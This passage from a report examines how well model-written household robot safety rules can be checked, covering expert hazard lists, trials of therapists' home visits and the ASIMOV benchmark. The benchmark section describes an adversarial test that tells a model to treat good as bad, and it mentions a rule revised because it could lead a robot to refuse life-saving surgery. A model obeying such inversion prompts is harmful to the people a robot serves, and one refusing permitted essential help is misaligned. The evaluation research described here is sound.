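- Nobody can verify before a system is in use that an analysis is complete, because some failures become known only through accidents.
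- Experienced engineers can legitimately disagree. Siddique says that five of them would draw five different fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to its possible causes.

Because of the first reason, experts need a precise description of the home and the resident, so that they all assess the same situation. The second reason is harder to address and applies to every expert list. The third is weaker when comparing hazards than when comparing whole analyses, because five different fault trees could all lead to the same outcome, such as a scalded child. The hospital teams are better evidence of disagreement because they listed different failures.

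Siddique also assumes in his calculations that "the complete set of safety-critical issues" exists, and he measures quality as the share of that set that people and models find. His argument is therefore best read as a claim that nobody can know the full set, not that none exists.

The competence shadow is the narrowing of engineers' hazard analysis when they read a model's analysis first. It has four parts. The model's list shapes what the engineers think of as a hazard. They spend most of their time checking its entries and little time searching for others. They doubt hazards that the model did not mention. Managers who see how fast the model works also give the engineers less time.

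Siddique multiplies these effects together. For one engineer reviewing a model's list, his formula can be written as

share found = m + (1 − m) × s × h

Here m is the share of hazards the model finds, h is the share the engineer would find alone, and s is the share of the engineer's ability that remains after the four effects. He sets m at 0.65 and h at 0.85. He gets s by multiplying one number for each effect, 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, which is about 0.10. Together, the engineer and the model then find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or 68 percent of the hazards.

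| Way of working | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% |
| Engineer reviews the model's list | 68% |
| Three engineers and the model work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineer writes a list, then asks the model what is missing | 90% |

These results come from a mathematical model, not an experiment. Siddique chose the model's values to illustrate plausible conditions, acknowledges that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, and calls for controlled studies.

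The comparison is also uneven because the combined lists come from three engineers and the reviewed list from one. With three reviewers, his formula gives 73 percent instead of 68. With one engineer, his formula for combined lists gives 84 percent, slightly less than the engineer would find alone. That is impossible if combining the lists only adds hazards, so the chosen values are inconsistent.

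The direction of the effect is more plausible than its size. Siddique cites research in other fields on people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. In one field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Safety engineers may be more sceptical than consultants or just as susceptible.

Until someone tests this, it is safest for experts in a household study to finish their lists before they see any of the model's rules. Adjudicators have to see the rules, so they should be a separate group from the experts who write the lists.

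### What an incomplete list can still show

An incomplete list can still help decide which of two models is better. Suppose the two engineers combine their independent lists into one reference list of 26 hazards. Model A covers 18 of them and model B covers 13, so their recall scores are 0.69 and 0.50.

If the overlap estimate is right, the reference is missing four hazards. In the worst case for model A, model B covers all four and model A covers none, but model A is still ahead, with 18 of 30 hazards to model B's 17. If model B had covered 15 of the original 26, the same four hazards would put it ahead with 19. The ranking is certain only if the lead is larger than the number of missing hazards, which could be much more than four if experts tend to miss the same hazards.

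A complete reversal of the models' ranking is unlikely, because the weaker model would have to find hazards that the stronger model and both engineers had missed. It could happen if the models had different information, for example if only model B could read the labels on medicine bottles. Even if the ranking was right, neither model's recall would be a reliable estimate of the share of all the home's hazards that it found.

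The comparison also has to treat both models equally. If experts review only model A's unmatched rules, the valid hazards in those rules will join the reference list, and model B will lose recall for any it missed. Valid hazards that appear only in model B's rules will still count as false alarms. The experts should therefore review both models' unmatched rules together, without knowing which model wrote each one.

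## Whether either list predicts real injuries

Two therapists could agree on every item of a checklist and still be wrong about which hazards injure people, so testing a list requires evidence of actual harm. Researchers have tested therapists' lists in randomised trials by removing hazards from homes and counting falls. For model-written rules, the nearest equivalent is a benchmark built partly from hospital injury reports.

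### Trials of therapists' home visits

If a therapist's list contains the hazards that make people fall, removing those hazards should reduce falls. In *Home environmental assessments and modification delivered by occupational therapists to reduce falls*, Cockayne, Pighills and colleagues (2021) tested this in England with 1,331 people aged 65 or over who had fallen in the past year or were afraid of falling. They randomly chose 430 people to be offered a therapist's visit, and the other 901 received usual care. Both groups received a leaflet about preventing falls and recorded their falls on monthly calendars for a year.

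The trial's protocol, *Can occupational therapist-led home environmental assessment prevent falls in older people?* by Cockayne, Pighills and colleagues (2018), describes the visit. The therapist asked about past falls and daily habits, then walked through the home with the resident, using a 57-item version of the Westmead checklist. The two agreed on a list of changes. The therapist removed some hazards on the spot and referred the resident to other services for equipment or minor building work.

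The visits did not reduce falls. People offered a visit fell about 17 percent more often than the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 percent fewer falls to 38 percent more. Cockayne and colleagues think the increase was probably due to chance. The group offered a visit happened to include a higher proportion of people with Parkinson's disease, which makes falls more likely. The visits may also have led people to report more of their falls.

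However, the trial was a weak test of the checklist. Therapists made an average of about 2.5 recommendations per home, and at follow-up they judged that only about half the residents had acted on most of the advice. Only 53 percent of the falls happened indoors, and 86 percent of those were in the person's own home, so fewer than half of all falls happened in the rooms the therapist had assessed. Many participants were also fitter than the therapists' usual patients. Some therapists skipped questions that seemed irrelevant, and one called off an assessment after learning that the woman's fall was a bicycle accident.

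A smaller American trial had better adherence. In *Home Hazard Removal to Reduce Falls Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, Stark, Keglovits and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 310 older people in St Louis to a hazard removal programme or usual care. Occupational therapy practitioners visited two or three times, arranged modifications such as grab bars, and returned after six months. After a year, residents reported still using 91 percent of the modifications.

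The programme did not significantly delay the first fall, which was the trial's main outcome. Half of the visited group fell at least once, compared with 53 percent of the control group. But the visited group had 1.5 falls per person per year and the control group 2.3, a 38 percent reduction after adjustment for balance and strength.

Two differences between the groups make that reduction less certain. Six people in the control group fell ten or more times, compared with two in the visited group, so a few frequent fallers could account for much of the difference in falls. The control group's homes also had more hazards at the start, an average of 16.1 compared with 10.0 in the visited group's homes.

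### Higher-risk people and everyone else

The latest Cochrane review, *Environmental interventions for preventing falls in older people living in the community* (Clemson, Stark and colleagues, 2023), combines the results of many such trials. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that people whose homes were assessed for hazards and made safer had fewer falls or injuries.

| Outcome and group | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
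|---|---|---|
| Falls, everyone | 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.91 |
| Falls, people at higher risk | 0.62 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Falls, people not selected for risk | 1.05 | 0.96 to 1.16 |
| Falls needing medical attention | 0.91 | 0.58 to 1.43 |
| Hospital stays after a fall | 0.96 | 0.87 to 1.06 |
| Fractures from a fall | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.02 |

Among 1,000 people at higher risk, falls would drop from 1,847 to 1,145 a year. People not selected for risk did not benefit, so the overall figure of 26 percent fewer falls describes neither group well. The difference between the groups also suggests that a hazard depends on the resident as well as the home.

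It is less clear who counts as at higher risk. The review's examples include people who have fallen in the past year. Three quarters of the participants in the English trial had done so, but the visits did not help the participants as a group. Cockayne and colleagues consider their participants to have been at low to moderate risk because few of the earlier falls were serious. Among participants who had recently needed hospital treatment for a fall, those who were visited fell 14 percent less often than those who were not, but the trial was too small to show whether the effect of the visits really differed between this subgroup and the rest.

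*Home hazard modification programs for reducing falls in older adults*, a separate analysis of ten trials, reports a reduction of only 7 percent. The analysis uses a risk ratio, which normally compares the share of people who fall at least once rather than the number of falls, so the closest figure from Clemson and colleagues is their 11 percent reduction in the number of people who fell.

The evidence is much weaker for injuries than for falls. The fracture result comes from only two studies, and the result for falls needing medical attention is compatible with anything from a 42 percent reduction to a 43 percent increase. Herness and Sanders (2023) conclude in their summary for doctors, also titled *Environmental Interventions for Preventing Falls in Older People Living in the Community*, that the programmes do not reduce fractures or hospital stays. That conclusion is too definite, because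 Cochrane, the organisation that published the review, says the studies had too little data to show whether hospital admissions fell.

A trial in New Zealand measured injuries more directly, using claims to the country's public accident insurer. According to the Health Research Council of New Zealand, researchers had 436 homes fitted with safety features such as handrails, grab rails and slip-resistant surfaces. The rate of injuries from falls was about 26 percent lower in the modified homes, and the rate of injuries most relevant to the modifications was 39 percent lower. We would expect a larger effect on relevant injuries if the modifications themselves prevented harm.

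### Why a trial can't check each hazard

These trials test a whole programme, which in St Louis included the checklist, repairs, equipment, new ways of doing tasks, education and a return visit. If a resident falls less often afterwards, the cause could be a brighter lamp, a grab bar or greater care on the stairs. Herness and Sanders note that the components vary between studies and are poorly defined, so it is unclear which matter most.

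The quality of the list is only one part of the result. As a rough approximation:

reduction in falls = share of falls caused by home hazards × share of those hazards on the list × share of listed hazards that someone fixes

The protocol by Cockayne and colleagues cites a review in which accidents and the environment were the main cause of 31 percent of falls, on average. If a therapist listed 80 percent of the relevant hazards and the resident fixed half of those listed, falls would drop by 0.31 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 12 percent. A therapist who listed only half the hazards would get the same result if the resident fixed 80 percent of those listed, so the trial could not distinguish the good list from the poor one.

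Testing hazards one at a time would take very large trials. Cockayne and colleagues calculate that their 1,331 participants gave them a 90 percent chance of detecting a 23 percent reduction in falls. If loose mats caused 5 percent of falls, a trial that removed only the mats would need about 26 times as many participants, or roughly 34,000, because the number needed rises steeply as the effect shrinks.

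Even an accurate list may not be enough to prevent injuries. *Preventing Hip (Proximal Femoral) Fractures* suggests that changing the home may not be enough without also addressing problems such as poor balance, weak eyesight or medication. In McKnight's, a trade publication, Clemson similarly says that reducing risk takes more than a checklist of hazards. A robot that obeyed every rule about mats and cables might therefore leave an older person almost as likely to fall as before.

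### From injury reports to robot rules

Nobody appears to have run a similar trial of model-written robot rules. The closest evidence comes from the ASIMOV benchmark, which Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind describe in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. In the paper, a constitution is a list of plain-language rules that a model receives before it judges whether an action is acceptable.

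One part of the benchmark starts from the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which collects reports from the emergency departments of about 100 US hospitals. Each report includes a short description, for example of a 19-year-old man who grabbed a hot flat iron. Sermanet and colleagues used 338,265 cases from 2023 and turned them into questions as follows:

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, imagined the situation before the injury from the point of view of the injured person or someone nearby, such as a parent.
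2. It wrote actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one example, a 68-year-old woman is about to stand on a chair to reach a high shelf, and the instruction is to stand on its very edge.
3. The researchers adjusted the mix of injury types so that the most common ones did not dominate.
4. For some questions, a model added a detail intended to reverse the right answer, which made the question harder.

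The rules came from edited pictures, not from these injury reports. The researchers took the pictures from videos of everyday tasks in homes and offices. Gemini suggested a dangerous change to each one, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made it. Gemini then wrote instructions for the new scene and rules to prevent the bad instructions. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

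A merging step built the constitution one rule at a time, leaving out rules that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones. In an amending step, a model then generated a case where a rule would give a bad result and revised the rule accordingly. For example, a robot that must never injure a human might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires it to minimise harm.

Ten rounds of amendment raised the average score of one generated constitution from 74.5 to 84.3 percent, the best result in the study, but lowered the score of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics from 75.1 to 67.7 percent.

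### What the 84.3 percent measures

The score is the share of questions on which the model's answer agreed with human judgements. Some of the situations came from injury reports, but people decided the correct answers by voting on whether each instruction was undesirable, which is broader than unsafe. Nobody checked whether following the rules would have prevented the original injuries.

The 84.3 percent is also an average of two conditions. In the normal condition, the model applied the rules. In the adversarial condition, the prompt included instructions to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow the constitution.

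| Rules | Written by | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best generated constitution | Gemini | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| Nine principles | Anthropic, an AI company | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| "Most Humans" | Sermanet | 85.0% | 66.8% | 75.9% |
| Three Laws of Robotics | Asimov, a science fiction writer | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Hippocratic Oath | Hippocrates and Lasagna | 85.6% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
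| No constitution | – | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |

Most of the generated constitution's lead comes from the adversarial condition. In the normal condition, it was only 4.1 percentage points ahead of the model with no constitution and 1.3 points ahead of Anthropic's principles. The three-word rule "Do no harm" scored 86.3 percent. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with no constitution is also uneven, because without rules the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable rather than whether it broke a rule.

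On the injury questions alone, in the normal condition, Gemini scored 89.7 percent without a constitution, 87.6 percent with Asimov's laws and 94.7 percent with the best generated rules. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.6, 92.0 and 93.2 percent. This is some evidence that rules generated from pictures also help with situations drawn from injury reports. But the injury questions used for evaluation have only 163 human labels. If each label counted once, Gemini's gain of about five points over no constitution would be roughly eight answers.

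None of the human-written rules came from a safety engineer's or therapist's analysis of a home. They are short statements of general principle, while the best generated constitution has 128 rules and nearly 300,000 characters. Sermanet and colleagues found that longer constitutions tended to be more robust in the adversarial condition, probably because specific rules rely less on the model's own judgment of good and bad. A detailed expert hazard list might have the same advantage. Sermanet and colleagues suggest robot safety standards as another possible source of rules, but did not use them in this study.

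The benchmark also names the action in every question. A constitution can score well if it leads the model to reject "stand on the very edge of the chair", even if it never mentions chairs, so the score doesn't measure how many household hazards the rules cover.

### Injury records as a reference

Reviewers could measure coverage more directly by reading injury reports and deciding, for each one, whether any rule on the model's list would have prevented a similar injury. Common causes of injury would then count for more than rare ones, unlike in ordinary recall.

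Suppose 100 injury reports from homes like the grandmother's include 60 falls, 15 scalds, 15 collisions and 10 poisonings. In the earlier example, the model covered every scald and collision hazard on the engineer's list, half of the fall hazards and none of the poisoning hazards. If the hazards within each category caused equal numbers of injuries, the model's rules would address 30 falls, 15 scalds and 15 collisions, or 60 percent of the injuries, compared with its 70 percent recall against the engineer's list.

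Hospital records omit near misses and most minor accidents. In the English trial, about half of the falls caused no injury, and only 3 percent caused a fracture. A bowl of soup that just misses a child would not appear in the records, although an engineer would want to know about it. The records also don't show how often people do something safely, so a common activity can look more dangerous than a rare one that carries a higher risk each time.

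Hospital reports describe what happened to people, and the danger may be different when a robot does the same task. The man in the report burned himself by grabbing a flat iron. The hot iron might not damage a robot's gripper, but the robot could still hand it to someone or put it down on a bed. Reports this short also rarely explain what led to the accident, such as who left the iron switched on.

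Some hazards are rare in the records because people already prevent them. A parent carrying soup usually notices a child and slows down without spilling the soup. A robot might make an emergency stop and throw the soup over the child, as in the *ARGOS* example, but the 2023 records probably contain few or no such injuries because so few homes had a robot that could carry soup. Product recalls, which *RECALL-MM* used, have a similar gap.

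Household robots could eventually supply some of the missing evidence by recording every emergency stop and dropped object. Someone would still have to decide which of those events nearly hurt a person, and the records would leave out cases where the robot nearly hurt a child it had not detected.
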